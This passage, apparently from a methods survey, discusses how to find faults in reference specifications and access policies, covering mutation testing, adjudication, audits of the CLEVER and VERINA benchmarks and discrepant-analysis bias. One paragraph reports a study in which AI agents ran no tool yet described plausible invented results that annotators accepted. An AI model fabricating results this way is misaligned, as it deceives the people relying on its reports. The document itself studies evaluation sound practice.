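Cases with known answers can reveal faults in the text as well as in the reference, provided that the answers come from somewhere else. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *VeriContest*, assembled 1,006 problems from programming-contest sites, each with a contract, a program and a proof. At least two experts reviewed each problem, and the researchers set five quality requirements:

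- **Code correctness and efficiency:** the contest site's automatic judge accepts the program within its time and memory limits.
- **Specification soundness:** Verus proves that the accepted program satisfies the contract.
- **Specification completeness:** reviewers and known-bad outputs are used to check that the contract rejects wrong answers.
- **Specification review:** reviewers look for unnecessary requirements that suit only one way of writing the program.
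- **High-quality test cases:** the tests include both correct and incorrect outputs.

The soundness requirement is weaker than its name suggests because a proof about one program, like the tests in Wang and colleagues' study, can't show that the contract rejects other correct answers. Only the human review guards against this problem.

The known-bad outputs were more effective. The researchers produced a median of 2,610 per problem by introducing bugs into correct programs or altering correct outputs. They ran 854 of the postconditions on these outputs, and 60 accepted at least one wrong answer. One problem is to find the first and last positions of a number in a sorted list, or return −1 twice if the number is absent. Its contract accepted the answer [−9, −8].

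Experts had already written or reviewed these contracts. Across all the checks, 132 of the 1,006 specifications (13.1%) needed correction. Expert review of the initial drafts found 45, the bad outputs exposed 60, a manual review of the postconditions that the tool couldn't run found 13, and a review of preconditions found 14.

The bad outputs worked as tests because they didn't depend on the postconditions. The inputs were less independent because the researchers generated them to satisfy each contract's precondition. If a precondition wrongly excluded an input, the tests would have excluded it too.

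When a contract is hard to run, a proof about a single case can replace the test. For the faulty sorting contract, Goldweber and colleagues use the verifier to try to prove that the contract rejects [42, 500] as the sorted version of [42, 1, 500]. The proof fails, but the verifier may only need more guidance to find one. They then try to prove that the contract accepts that output, and this proof succeeds, which shows that the contract is wrong. The method needs no program, so a researcher can use it as soon as the contract is written.

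For an access policy, the cases are requests that the owner is sure should be permitted or denied. The clinic's head of records might list a nurse reading a current patient's record, which the policy should permit, and a former employee reading the same record, which it should deny.

### Mutation

A reference policy that passes every listed case may still be wrong on cases that aren't listed. Researchers use mutation testing to look for such gaps. They make one small change to the policy, producing a mutant, and rerun the cases. If at least one decision changes, the cases have "killed" the mutant. If none does, either the list lacks a case that would expose the change, or the mutant makes the same decisions as the original on every possible case.

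Martin and Xie brought this method to access-control policies with 11 kinds of change, such as removing a rule's condition or turning a permit rule into a deny rule. To see how it works, suppose part of the clinic's reference has three rules and denies everything else:

1. Clinicians on a patient's care team may read the patient's record.
2. Clinicians on a patient's care team may amend the record while on shift.
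3. Nobody may read or amend a sealed record.

The clinic has four test cases:

- A: a team member on shift reads an ordinary record (permit).
- B: a team member on shift amends an ordinary record (permit).
- C: a clinician outside the team reads an ordinary record (deny).
- D: a team member on shift reads a sealed record (deny).

The reference passes all four. Changing one rule at a time gives these results:

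| Change | Case that detects it |
|---|---|
| Delete rule 1 | A |
| Delete rule 2 | B |
| Delete rule 3 | D |
| Remove "on a patient's care team" from rule 1 | C |
| Remove "on a patient's care team" from rule 2 | None |
| Remove "while on shift" from rule 2 | None |
| Make rule 3 apply only to the care team | None possible |

The last mutant is equivalent to the reference because the policy already denies everyone outside the team. The cases therefore detect four of the six changes that matter. To detect the other two, the clinic needs one case in which a clinician outside the team amends a record on shift and another in which a team member amends a record off shift.

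Someone who knows what the clinic wants has to supply the answers to the new cases. If the administrator copies them from the reference, the reference will pass whether or not it is right. But if the head of records says that clinicians often finish their notes after a shift ends, the off-shift case has exposed a wrong rule. The mutation raised a question nobody had asked, but it couldn't by itself show that the rule was wrong.

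Exercising every rule is not enough to check a policy. On one real policy with 13 rules, Martin and Xie's 50 random requests exercised 92% of the rules but killed only 31 of 157 mutants. Six of those requests exercised just as many rules but killed only ten. Some of the surviving mutants may have been equivalent to the original policy, since the researchers' tool couldn't identify every such case.

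Removing rules from a policy can also show whether a set of scenarios tests them. In *ToolGuardian*, Ravindran and Deochake (2026) wrote a policy for AI agents' use of tools, including rules against risky combinations such as reading sensitive data and then using the network. The full policy decided all 20 of their scenarios correctly. Performance dropped substantially when they removed the rules on combinations and the rules that compare a tool's behaviour with its description, so the scenarios test those rules.

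For contracts, a proof can replace the test cases. Goldweber and colleagues change a contract and check whether the program's existing proof still works. They discard changes that make the contract looser, because a program that meets a contract also meets any looser version. If the proof still works for a stricter contract, the program does more than the original contract requires, and a person has to judge whether the original should have required it. In the sorting example, changing "each number is at most the next" to "each number is less than the next" would forbid repeated numbers. A program that always returns an empty list still meets the stricter contract, which suggests that the original is missing a requirement. Using all their methods, the researchers found ten faults in the six published systems.

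Other researchers alter the system instead of the specification. *Towards Strengthening Formal Specifications with Mutation Model Checking* (Cordy, Lazreg and colleagues, 2023) introduced random faults into system models in two case studies. The specifications detected only 40% of the faults in one and 60% in the other. *MutDafny* (Amaral, Mendes and Campos, 2025) presents a tool that uses mutation to find weak Dafny specifications.

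### A second author

The check that takes the most work is to have two people write the reference independently from the same source, then compare the two versions with a solver. Each request on which the versions differ reveals either a mistake by one writer or a passage that the two writers read differently.

Reviewers who work separately can be compared in the same way. Xie and colleagues' two reviewers initially disagreed about 21 of the 152 postconditions that the tool couldn't run, and ten of those 21 were incomplete. The full review of the 152 found only three more incomplete ones. The reviewers also disagreed about 13 preconditions, all of which needed correction. Disagreement was a good guide to faults, but these counts leave out any that both reviewers missed.

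It is tempting to estimate the number of shared mistakes by multiplying the two authors' error rates. Yi (2026), in *Double Triangle Annotation*, does this for pairs of AI models that transcribed a nineteenth-century French medical directory. The error rates for one pair were 8.7% and 4.4%, so Yi calculates that both models are wrong on at most 0.087 × 0.044, or about 0.4%, of fields. (The two rates are for words, and a field can contain several words, so the rate for fields is probably higher.)

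The chance that both authors are wrong is the chance that the first is wrong multiplied by the chance that the second is wrong when the first is. This equals the product of their separate error rates only if their errors are independent. Yi states this assumption and pairs models from different companies to make it more plausible.

Two people who write policies from the same guidelines are unlikely to make independent errors. Suppose each policy gets 50 of the clinic's 1,000 requests wrong. If the errors were independent, the policies would share about 1,000 × 0.05 × 0.05 = 2.5 of them. But if 30 of each policy's errors come from a rule that the guidelines leave out, the policies share all 30. Their remaining errors, if independent, add less than one more, so the true number is about 12 times the estimate. A solver would find about 39 requests on which the two policies differ, but none of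 those 30 shared errors.

When two people get the same item wrong, comparing their work can reveal the mistake in a transcription but not in a policy. Two people who misread an address will often write different things, but a request has only one wrong decision, so two policy authors who both get it wrong always agree.

Yi suggests testing the independence assumption by having people check a random sample of the items the models agree on. In the clinic example, about 3.2% of the agreed decisions are wrong, so a sample of 100 would contain about three errors. The people checking the sample must know what the clinic wants and not rely on the guidelines.

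Gurram's study shows that annotators can agree and still be wrong when they share inadequate information. Three annotators judged whether agents had completed 100 tasks and were unanimous on 91. An automatic validator checked 85 of the tasks against the tools' actual outputs, and its verdicts differed from the annotators' majority on 18. The outputs supported the validator in 16 of those cases and were unclear in the other two. In eight of the 18, the agent had run no tool and had described a plausible result. The annotators had seen only a description of each task, so they could not tell that the result was invented.

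Automated auditors can also miss faults. The two agents in the Vero audit found 33 and 30 of the 38 faulty specifications, with 25 in common. If they had worked independently and every fault had been equally easy to find, this overlap would imply that together they missed only one or two others. But some faults are harder to find than others, and both agents could have missed the harder ones.

### Well-formed rules that state the wrong intent

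All these checks find malformed and inconsistent references more readily than references whose rules are well formed but state the wrong intent. The rule behind the clinic's 18 wrong permissions, which lets staff keep access after they leave a patient's care team, is valid and contradicts nothing. If the guidelines say that "staff who have treated a patient may read the record", the rule also agrees with the guidelines, and a second author would probably write the same one. A list of known cases exposes the error only if someone thinks to include a former team member. Mutation could prompt someone to add that case, because changing "has been on the team" to "is on the team" alters the decisions only for former members.

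The five wrong denials are harder to find because they come from a missing rule. There is no rule to mutate, so only a case about covering staff would reveal them.

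## Using disagreements to find faults in the reference

All these checks could miss two faults in the clinic's reference, because nobody thought to ask about former team members or covering staff. Comparing the reference with a generated policy can expose such faults by chance. If the model's policy denies a request from a former team member and the reference permits it, a solver will return that request. In a step called adjudication, someone who knows what the clinic wants, such as the head of records, then decides which policy is wrong.

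### How adjudication works

If the clinic's generated policy and its reference make no mistakes in common, they differ on 37 of the 1,000 requests. The clinic can sort these 37 by which policy allows the request before anyone decides which policy is right.

| Direction | Requests | Reference wrong | Generated policy wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the reference permits | 23 | 18 | 5 |
| Only the generated policy permits | 14 | 5 | 9 |

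The clinic doesn't know the last two columns until the head of records fills them in. Grouping the requests by rule makes this quicker. If all 18 wrong permissions come from the rule about former team members, one answer from the head of records settles them all. The administrator then corrects the reference, and the clinic scores the generated policy again. Its score rises from 96.3% to 98.6%, which is its true accuracy.

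The direction of a difference suggests where to look first. For contracts, it also determines what evidence a reviewer can find. If the generated contract accepts an output that the reference rejects, as with the answer [9] for `min_sublist`, a reviewer can judge that output. But if the generated contract has the stricter postcondition and Verus has proved that the program meets it, running the program will never produce a counterexample, so a reviewer has to ask whether the task calls for the extra requirement. Wang and colleagues recommend checking the reference in such cases, but they warn that direction alone doesn't show which contract is defective.

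### The audit of CLEVER

*Isomorphism Is Not Enough* audits CLEVER and is the most thorough published adjudication of this kind. Each of CLEVER's 161 tasks has an English description of a small program and a handwritten reference specification in Lean. In the first half of a task, a system must write its own specification from the English and prove it equivalent to the reference. In the second half, it must write a program and prove that the program meets the reference.

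The researchers ran three agent systems on every task: Claude Code with Claude Opus 4.6, Codex CLI with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. In the first run, the agent wrote a specification from the English description alone. A fresh copy of the same agent then received both specifications and tried to prove them equivalent. If it couldn't, it had to say why and give a supporting argument or counterexample. Claude gave these verdicts:

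| Claude's verdict in the first run | Tasks | Counts as valid | Counts as accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proved equivalent | 59 | Yes | Yes |
| Fault in the reference only | 66 | Yes | No |
| Both specifications defensible | 22 | Yes | No |
| Fault in its own specification | 9 | No | No |
| Fault in both | 1 | No | No |
| Ran out of time | 4 | No | No |

The first three rows add up to the 147 valid specifications, or 91.3%, and the first row gives CLEVER's own score of 36.6%. A proof checker confirmed the 59 matches in the first row. Claude judged the other 88 valid when assessing its own work, and the researchers inspected those judgements and found them reliable.

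The third figure, 72.5%, excludes tasks with faulty references. To identify them, the researchers combined the first run with two more, in which Claude had extra instructions or wrote several candidate specifications. They counted a reference as faulty if Claude judged it faulty in any run, which gave 80 faulty references. They also excluded one task because both specifications relied on a faulty helper function. Claude's first run had matches on 58 of the 80 remaining tasks, which the researchers considered sound.

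One flag in three runs is weak grounds for calling a reference faulty, but Claude flagged the references for 73 of the 81 excluded tasks at least twice. The researchers then sent their findings to CLEVER's authors, with a summary and a longer argument for each, and the authors reviewed and accepted them all. They also agreed that 13 other tasks had two defensible readings, and that fixed parts of the benchmark made four tasks impossible, including one that would have required a proof of the Collatz conjecture.

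GPT-5.4 and Kimi provide a further check, because the list of faulty references didn't use their verdicts. Between them, they flagged the reference as faulty on 77 of the 81 tasks. GPT-5.4 also flagged eight references that the audit considers sound, and Kimi flagged one of those too. The researchers ran GPT-5.1 on 16 random tasks because its training data predates CLEVER. It flagged seven of the nine faulty references in the sample and none of the others, so the models' verdicts don't seem to depend on having seen the benchmark in training.

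With the extra instructions, Claude's valid specifications rose from 147 to 157, but its accepted ones fell from 59 to 56. A developer who had only CLEVER's score would have concluded that the instructions did harm.

### What was wrong with the references

More than half of the faulty references contained slips in the use of Lean. The researchers had Claude classify the errors. Five tasks had errors of two kinds and are counted twice, so the counts below add up to 85.

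| Kind of error | Tasks | Example |
|---|---|---|
| "And" where the author needed "if … then" | 15 | No result is acceptable when the divisor is zero |
| Missing parentheses | 12 | A program that always returns −1 passes |
| A requirement that covers invalid inputs | 7 | A list must have length n even when n is negative |
| Other traps in Lean | 16 | 3 − 5 comes out as 0, so a negative score becomes zero |
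| Wrong meaning | 21 | The specification picks the smallest prime in a list instead of the largest |
| A missing or excessive requirement | 14 | The digits of a binary number need not be 0 or 1 |

The first kind is easy to miss when reading. "The divisor is positive and the result is the remainder" is false for a divisor of zero, whatever the program returns, so no program can satisfy it on every input. "If the divisor is positive, the result is the remainder" avoids this problem because it allows any result when the divisor is zero.

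Claude's own errors were different. Most were missing requirements, and very few were mistakes in Lean. The difference helps adjudication because two specifications with different weaknesses are more likely to disagree where one of them is wrong.

Comparing specifications exposed many more faults than trying to use the references did. When Claude wrote programs and tried to prove that they met the 81 faulty references, it blamed the reference on only 44 tasks. On 34 others, it proved that its program met the faulty reference, so the proof didn't reveal the fault. This was especially common when the fault made the reference looser and therefore easier to satisfy. Claude met 13 of those 17 references, but only 21 of the other 64.

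### When two impossible specifications count as equivalent

A match can also be worthless. CLEVER treats two specifications as equivalent if every program that meets one on all inputs also meets the other on all inputs. With P and Q for the specifications, f for a program and x for an input, the system has to prove:

∀f: (∀x: P(f, x)) ↔ (∀x: Q(f, x))

The symbol ∀ means "for every" and ↔ means "if and only if". Suppose P requires n + 1 on every input n except 0, where it requires a number that is both odd and even. Suppose Q requires 0 on every input except 7, where it also requires a number that is both odd and even. No program can meet P at 0 or Q at 7, so no program meets either one on all inputs. Both sides of the formula are therefore false for every program, which makes the formula true, even though no answer satisfies both P and Q on any input.

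Claude proved two empty equivalences of this kind, both on tasks the audit had marked as faulty. The researchers suggest comparing the specifications one input at a time, or requiring a program that provably meets each one. The four implications in Wang and colleagues' study avoid the problem because they compare individual inputs and outputs.

### Faults in VERINA

*Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* describes a similar exercise on the VERINA benchmark. The researchers built a system that writes Lean specifications from English and compared its output with the references on 188 tasks. They used Aristotle, an AI prover, to look for proofs of equivalence, and examined the remaining pairs by hand.

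| Outcome | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Generated specification equivalent to the reference | 150 |
| Fault in the reference | 16 |
| Preconditions differ, but the generated one is acceptable | 14 |
| Ambiguous description | 3 |
| Generated specification stricter than the task requires | 2 |
| Generated specification wrong | 3 |

The researchers attributed 16 of the 38 differences to faults in the reference and five to their own system. They had an interest in finding the reference at fault, but the VERINA team acknowledged and addressed 15 of the 16 faults, and the last was still under review. Twelve of the faulty references had postconditions that were too loose, and the other four had wrong postconditions.

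Most of these faults could be found without comparison. The researchers also ran automatic tests that took a known input and answer from the benchmark and searched for a different answer that the reference would accept. The tests found 13 of the 16 faults in nine minutes without using a language model, while checking equivalence took about eight hours. It makes sense to run such tests first and save people's time for the differences that remain.

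The same tests did worse on CLEVER. They found faults in 17 specifications, and 14 of these are among the 80 that the audit later listed, so they missed 66. Two of the other three are tasks where both readings are defensible, according to the audit.

### Screening references with many models' output

A benchmark with hundreds of references may produce more disagreements than anyone can review. Wang and colleagues used patterns in their 7,081 accepted files to decide which of the 762 references to look at. They selected a reference if it showed at least one of five signals:

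- The reference fails the vacuity check.
- A generated postcondition accepts every output and still implies the reference's postcondition, which must then accept every output too.
- A generated contract for the task has a precondition that admits no input.
- The task has at least six accepted files, and at least 80% of them, from three or more models, have a postcondition that implies the reference's while Verus rejects the reverse implication.
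- The same pattern appears in the preconditions, with the generated contracts admitting every input that the reference admits and apparently more.

The last two signals flag a difference as suspicious when several models produce it. One model may add a requirement arbitrarily, but if most files from several models contain it, the reference may be wrong to omit it.

The signals selected 61 references. Two judges separately compared each reference with its program and agreed on 57. An expert then reviewed all 61 and settled the four on which the judges disagreed. The review found 36 candidate defects. Twenty references lacked a guarantee, seven stated a condition incorrectly, six were vacuous, and three involved properties that a Verus contract can't express.

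Wang and colleagues picked the 61 references because they looked suspicious, and nobody reviewed the other 701, so the 59% can't be applied to the whole benchmark. If all 36 candidates are real defects, at least 4.7% of the 762 references are defective, and the true share could be much higher. The judges also compared each contract with the reference program instead of the task's requirements, so they would have passed a contract that shared a mistake with its program.

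The researchers repaired one reference to show how adjudication can change a score. The task, `min_array`, is to find the smallest number in an array, but the reference never required the answer to be in the array. A contract that requires only a number no larger than any element would accept 1 as the minimum of [3, 5]. A comment in the file indicates that the guarantee was lost when someone translated the task from Dafny.

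All 11 accepted files for this task, from five models, required the answer to be in the array, and all had failed the comparison for that reason. The researchers added this guarantee to the reference, along with the extra material Verus needed to prove it. The unchanged program met the new contract, and ten of the 11 generated contracts were now provably equivalent to it. The last one failed only because the comparison included empty arrays, which the contract excludes. The researchers chose this one repair as a demonstration, so it doesn't show how often repairs will work this well.

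### How reviewers can blame the wrong side

Agreement among models is weaker evidence than it looks, because they learn from much of the same text and may misread a task in the same way. In the CLEVER audit, GPT-5.4 twice wrote a specification with the same error as the reference, and Kimi did so once. If several models had misread a description in the same way, the signals that Wang and colleagues used could have flagged a correct reference as suspect.

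A stricter contract may also include requirements that the task doesn't contain. The system tested on VERINA added requirements like this twice, including a rule for breaking ties, because it favored specifications with a single right answer. Wang and colleagues recommend adopting a shared guarantee only if the task requires it and the existing program provably meets it. The second condition gives little protection against unnecessary requirements, because a `min_sublist` program that always returns the first of several equally short lists also meets a contract that wrongly requires the first.

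Whether a model's output is stricter than the reference depends partly on the model. Among the tasks in CLEVER's first run where each model judged both specifications defensible, Claude's was stricter than the reference in 15 cases and looser in one, while GPT-5.4's was stricter in four and looser in 12. A team that used only Claude would have got a different impression of the same references from a team that used only GPT-5.4.

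Even careful reviewers can find it hard to distinguish an error from an unusual reading. One CLEVER task asks for a string with the case of every letter flipped. The reference requires each output letter to have the opposite case from the input letter, but doesn't require it to be the same letter, so it would accept "xYz" for "AbC". The audit lists this among the 80 errors, yet elsewhere it describes the reading as "uncommon but defensible". The count of 80 therefore depends somewhat on which unusual readings the reviewers treated as errors.

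Reviewers may also favour whichever side has the better explanation, and language models write fluent explanations. The CLEVER team accepted every finding it received, which we would expect if the findings were all correct, but also if the reviewers tended to defer to well-written arguments. The second explanation is less likely because many of the findings rest on concrete counterexamples that a reader can check. A stronger test would have included equally polished arguments against some sound references, to see whether the team rejected those arguments.

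Access policies allow a simpler safeguard. The solver returns a specific request that one policy permits and the other denies, such as a request to read a patient's file from a nurse who left the care team last week. The clinic can ask the head of records whether the nurse may read the file without saying which policy permits it or showing them either policy or any explanation.

### Errors that both policies make

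Even a perfect adjudicator who looks only at disagreements will miss every request on which both policies are wrong. If the clinic then recalculates the score, the new score will overstate the generated policy's accuracy. How much it does so depends on how many of the generated policy's 14 errors the reference shares. The following table assumes that the clinic corrects only the disputed requests and that every ruling is right.

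| Shared errors | Requests in dispute | Score before | Score after | True accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37 | 96.3% | 98.6% | 98.6% |
| 7 | 23 | 97.7% | 99.3% | 98.6% |
| 14 | 9 | 99.1% | 100% | 98.6% |

In the last row, the reference is wrong on all nine disputed requests. Once the clinic corrects them, the two policies are identical, and the generated policy gets a perfect score even though it still has 14 errors.

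Reviewing only the disagreements can raise the generated policy's score but never lower it. A ruling on a disputed request either leaves a miss as it was or turns it into a match, and nobody reviews the existing matches. If r is again the reference error and b is the share of requests on which only the reference is wrong, the new score is too high by r − b, the share on which both are wrong.

Researchers who evaluate medical tests call this procedure discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. They run a new test and an older one on every patient, use a third test when the first two disagree, and recalculate the new test's accuracy. *Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* (1998) finds that this usually makes the new test look better than it is, and that the size of the bias depends on the accuracy of the tests involved.

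Some researchers have defended the method by arguing that its estimates of specificity are less biased than those from a comparison with the older test alone. Hadgu (2001), in *Discrepant analysis*, disputes this and calls the method unscientific. The clinic example shows how both positions can seem reasonable. If the policies' errors are independent, they share fewer than 0.5 errors per 1,000 requests on average. Adjudication then raises the score from 96.4%, more than two percentage points too low, to within 0.05 points of the true value. But if the policies share all 14 errors, adjudication raises the score from half a point too high to 1.4 points too high.

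The score differs from the true accuracy by the difference between b and r − b before adjudication, and by r − b afterwards. Adjudication therefore brings the score closer to the truth only if the generated policy repeats fewer than a third of the reference's errors. A clinic whose reference and generated policy both come from the same guidelines can't assume the overlap is that small.

In its *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* (2007), the FDA, the US drug regulator, says it knows of no valid way to estimate sensitivity and specificity by using a third test only on the cases where the first two disagree, even when the third test is the best available. This procedure can show which of the first two tests is right more often, but not by how much. To get unbiased estimates, researchers must also check at least some of the cases on which the tests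 agree. The FDA adds that repeating either of the original tests provides no useful information about performance. Asking a model to judge its own disagreements with a reference is uncomfortably similar to repeating a test, which is why the judgments of CLEVER's authors and the other two models matter so much.

The practice has continued in medicine. *Evaluation of the high-throughput RespiV PlexPlus multiplex assay* retested stored samples on which two tests for respiratory viruses disagreed, then scored both tests against the majority result of the three tests. Where the first two agreed, they already formed a majority, so the third test could not have changed the result. *Multicenter evaluation of the BIOFIRE Joint Infection Panel* took a better approach by investigating the discrepancies and reporting the findings without changing the original performance figures.

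Adjudicating each model's disagreements separately can also rank the models wrongly. The clinic's second model made 20 errors and shared ten of them with the reference. If the clinic adjudicates that model's disagreements separately, its score rises to 99.0%. The first model, with 14 errors and none in common with the reference, gets 98.6%. The worse model scores higher because half of its errors match the reference and are never reviewed. The clinic can avoid this by pooling both models' disagreements, repairing the reference once and scoring both models against the result. In this example, the first model's disagreements expose all 23 of the reference's errors, so both scores are correct.

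Correcting a rule in a policy can also fix decisions that nobody disputed, which is an advantage policies have over patients. Suppose the two policies share all 14 errors, so that only nine of the reference's 18 wrong permissions are in dispute. If the administrator corrects the rule about former team members instead of the nine individual decisions, all 18 disappear. A new comparison then reveals the generated policy's nine wrong permissions and gives it a score of 99.1%. The five wrong denials for covering staff stay hidden because both policies still lack the rule that would allow those requests.

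CLEVER's figure of 72.5% is open to the same objection. The researchers removed a task when Claude disagreed with its reference and said the reference was wrong. They kept tasks on which Claude had matched the reference and never said it was wrong, and the findings they sent to the CLEVER team didn't cover those 65 matches. The researchers found the faulty helper function by looking through Claude's matches themselves. Claude had proved the two specifications equivalent because both used that function, so no disagreement would have revealed the fault.

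At least one other shared error may remain. The automatic tests in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier* flagged the reference for task 96 as too loose, and CLEVER's authors acknowledged the problem. In the audit, GPT-5.4 also judged that reference faulty. But Claude had written an equivalent specification, so the audit counts the reference as sound and GPT-5.4's judgment as a false alarm. The two studies may have used different versions of the benchmark. If they used the same version, Claude's specification left out the same requirement as the reference and was counted as correct.

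The clinic should therefore send the head of records a random sample of the requests on which the policies agree, mixed in with the disputed ones. It can also use this sample to calculate a corrected estimate of accuracy. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology*, a review of ways to evaluate medical tests without a perfect reference, likewise notes that researchers typically advise against discrepant analysis in its original form and that others have proposed modified versions.

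## Scoring against a reference that leaves rules out

The clinic's reference has no rule for staff who cover for others, although the head of records has no doubt that they should have access. This differs from cases that the owners themselves haven't decided. How the omission affects a score depends partly on what happens to a request that matches no rule.

### What silence means

The Cedar documentation justifies denying by default on the grounds that readers then have to understand only what each policy says, "not what it doesn't". This helps readers see what access a policy grants, but not whether the policy is complete, because a forgotten permit rule shows up only as a denial that looks like any other. According to AWS's *Understanding Cedar policies*, the same default applies to AI agents' tool calls in Amazon's agent platform.

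Contracts have the opposite default, because a postcondition accepts every output that it doesn't rule out. A missing guarantee, the most common defect that Wang and colleagues found in their references, therefore lets wrong answers through. Guardrails that list forbidden actions work the same way, so the generated airline rules that lacked the ban on paying with a travel certificate would have allowed the payment.

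A policy can also leave a request neither permitted nor denied. OASIS's *acal core v1.0 csd01*, a standards body's draft of a policy language, has four possible decisions: Permit, Deny, Indeterminate (for example, because of an error) and NotApplicable. The draft doesn't define what the basic kind of program that enforces these decisions should do on NotApplicable. *xacml to authzen*, a draft for translating four such decisions into true or false, turns everything except Permit into false by default, but an operator can map NotApplicable to true. The same policy can therefore block or allow everything it doesn't cover, depending on a setting outside the policy. If a study runs the reference under one setting and the generated policy under the other, they will disagree on every request that neither covers.

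| Convention | A request that neither policy covers | A correct extra rule in the generated policy |
|---|---|---|
| Deny by default | Both deny it, which counts as agreement | A permit rule looks like a wrong permission |
| Allow by default | Both allow it, which counts as agreement | A ban looks like a wrong denial |
| Not judged | It drops out of the score | It doesn't affect the score |

Under either default, two policies that leave out the same rule agree, so comparing them can't reveal an error caused by the omission. Setting the request aside avoids the false agreement but still doesn't reveal the error.

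A researcher who would prefer to set such requests aside may no longer be able to identify them. In *Auditing the Hand-Written Inputs of Learned Access Control*, Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati (2026) sort requests into those where the matching rules agree, those where they conflict, and gaps, where no rule matches. They point out that policy-mining methods produce policies that decide every request, mostly by denying whatever no rule permits. Someone who receives only the decisions can't tell a denial the owner wanted from one nobody thought about.

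Even a written rule can fail to apply, because Cedar skips any rule that causes an error during evaluation. In an example from the documentation, one rule lets Jane do anything with a certain photo, and another forbids anyone but the owner from viewing photos tagged "Private". If the photo has that tag but the system has no record of its owner, the ownership test causes an error, so Cedar skips the ban and Jane can view the photo. A reference with this fault looks complete but in effect lacks a rule for some requests.

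### Two generators and fifty rules

Suppose a hospital's intent consists of 50 permit rules. Its reference lists 40 of them, all correct, and leaves out the other ten. Two generators each write a policy:

- Generator A proposes 45 rules. The reference contains 34 of them, eight are correct but missing from the reference, and three are wrong.
- Generator B proposes 36 rules. The reference contains 35 of them, and one is wrong.

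Studies that compare lists of rules usually report three measures. Precision is the share of the proposed rules that are in the reference. Recall is the share of the reference's rules that the generator proposed. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two, a kind of average that stays low if either one is low. It simplifies to:

F1 = 2 × matching rules ÷ (rules proposed + rules in the reference)

To get the true values, we replace the 40 rules of the reference with the 50 that the hospital intends.

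| | A, measured | A, true | B, measured | B, true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Precision | 34/45 = 75.6% | 42/45 = 93.3% | 35/36 = 97.2% | 35/36 = 97.2% |
| Recall | 34/40 = 85.0% | 42/50 = 84.0% | 35/40 = 87.5% | 35/50 = 70.0% |
| F1 | 80.0% | 88.4% | 92.1% | 81.4% |

A is the better generator, but the study ranks B well ahead. A scores lower because its eight correct extra rules count as false positives (rules that a generator proposes and the reference lacks). B produced none of the ten rules that the reference omits, but the comparison doesn't count these as misses, so B's recall looks 17.5 points higher than it is.

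A generator that wrote all 50 intended rules and nothing else would have a measured precision of 80% and an F1 of 88.9%, still below B's score. A less complete reference would lower the score much further. The hand-coded guardrails for medical-record agents covered 23 of 88 rules. If those guardrails were the reference and each counted as one rule, a generator that wrote all 88 rules and nothing else would get an F1 of 41.4%.

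Tuning a generator against a reference that leaves rules out can raise its measured score while making its output less accurate. If A's developers deleted the eight correct rules that the reference omits, A's measured F1 would rise from 80.0% to 88.3%, but its true F1 would fall from 88.4% to 78.2%.

The problem remains when a study counts requests instead of rules. Precision is then the share of requests permitted by the generated policy that the reference also permits, so a correct permission for covering staff still counts against the generated policy. Accuracy, the share of all decisions that match, has a further weakness because it gives credit for every request that both policies deny. In the sparsest of the tables that More and Sural used, only 29 of the 225 requests should be permitted, so a policy that denied everything would be 87.1% accurate with a recall of zero. Gemini 2.5 Pro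 had a similar result on that table when the prompt allowed deny rules as well as permit rules, with an accuracy of 0.87 and a precision of 0.00. F1 would have shown the failure because it doesn't count the requests that both policies deny.

### Scoring recall only

The easiest remedy is to stop penalising extra rules and report recall alone. A would then lose no points for its eight correct extras, but it would lose none for its three wrong ones either. More and Sural note that a policy that permits every request has perfect recall. On their sparsest table, its precision would be 12.9%. Wrong extra permit rules expose data, so this remedy discards the part of the score that a security team would probably care about most.

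Measuring recall doesn't correct the ranking here. B still scores higher, at 87.5% to A's 85.0%, because A gets no credit for rules missing from the reference. Recall against an incomplete reference measures how much of a known list a generator recovers. That can be worth knowing, for instance if the list holds the hospital's most important rules, but a study should describe it that way.

### Judging the extra rules by hand

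Alternatively, someone who knows the hospital's intent can review the 12 extra rules, 11 from A and one from B. The reviewer would approve eight of A's rules and reject A's other three and B's one.

The researcher then has to add the approved rules to the reference. If the researcher only stopped counting them as errors, A's precision would rise to 93.3%, but its recall would stay at 34 out of 40. Its F1 would be 89.0%, still below B's 92.1%. Adding the eight rules brings the reference to 48, and rescoring gives A an F1 of 90.3% and B 83.3%. The ranking is now right, but both scores are about two points too high because the reference still lacks the last two rules, which neither generator proposed.

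Twelve judgments take little work, but the work grows with every new generator. Each may propose rules that nobody has judged yet, and each rule the reviewer approves changes the reference, so the earlier generators need rescoring.

A study from another field gives some idea of how many apparent false positives a hand check can clear. *Tree-of-Concerns* (2026) describes a system that looks for limitations that scientific papers have but don't state, and scores it against an incomplete gold list. The researchers classified 100 outputs that matched nothing on the list:

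| Classification | Outputs |
|---|---|
| A real limitation, but more specific than the gold entry | 40 |
| Plausibly valid, but not on the list | 27 |
| Already stated in the paper, so outside the task | 20 |
| Factually incorrect | 13 |

Two-thirds were therefore not strictly errors. The researchers were judging their own system, and "plausibly valid" is a lower standard than "what the hospital wants", so the figure shouldn't be applied to access rules. The largest category does have a counterpart in access rules, though. If the reference has one rule for doctors and nurses and the generator writes a separate rule for each, both may fail to match it, even though together they permit the same requests. A solver that compares permitted requests would clear these cases automatically, leaving the reviewer with real differences in access.

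### A floor and a ceiling

A more thorough remedy is to replace the single reference with two boundaries. The floor is the set of requests that a policy must allow, and the ceiling is the set beyond which it may allow nothing. Writing L for the floor, U for the ceiling and P for the requests that the generated policy permits, the policy passes if:

L ⊆ P ⊆ U

The symbol ⊆ means "is contained in". A solver can check each half separately, just as it does when comparing two policies.

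AutoCedar builds its targets this way, and Vatsa and colleagues work through the album example in full. The musician's document has six sentences. One only introduces the album, and another says that the app should deny any request the document doesn't describe. Three give the rules for downloads, and the last lets fans stream a track once it is released.

AutoCedar treats each way of getting access as a branch and calculates a floor for it by combining the branch's conditions with any ban on the whole action. This gives three floors:

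- A member of the album's band downloads a track that isn't under embargo.
- The producer downloads a track that isn't under embargo.
- A fan streams a released track.

The document says its lists are complete, so the ceiling for each action is everything that action's floors allow, combined. There are two ceilings, one for downloading and one for streaming. AutoCedar also checks that the policy never causes an error on either action, which brings the total to seven checks.

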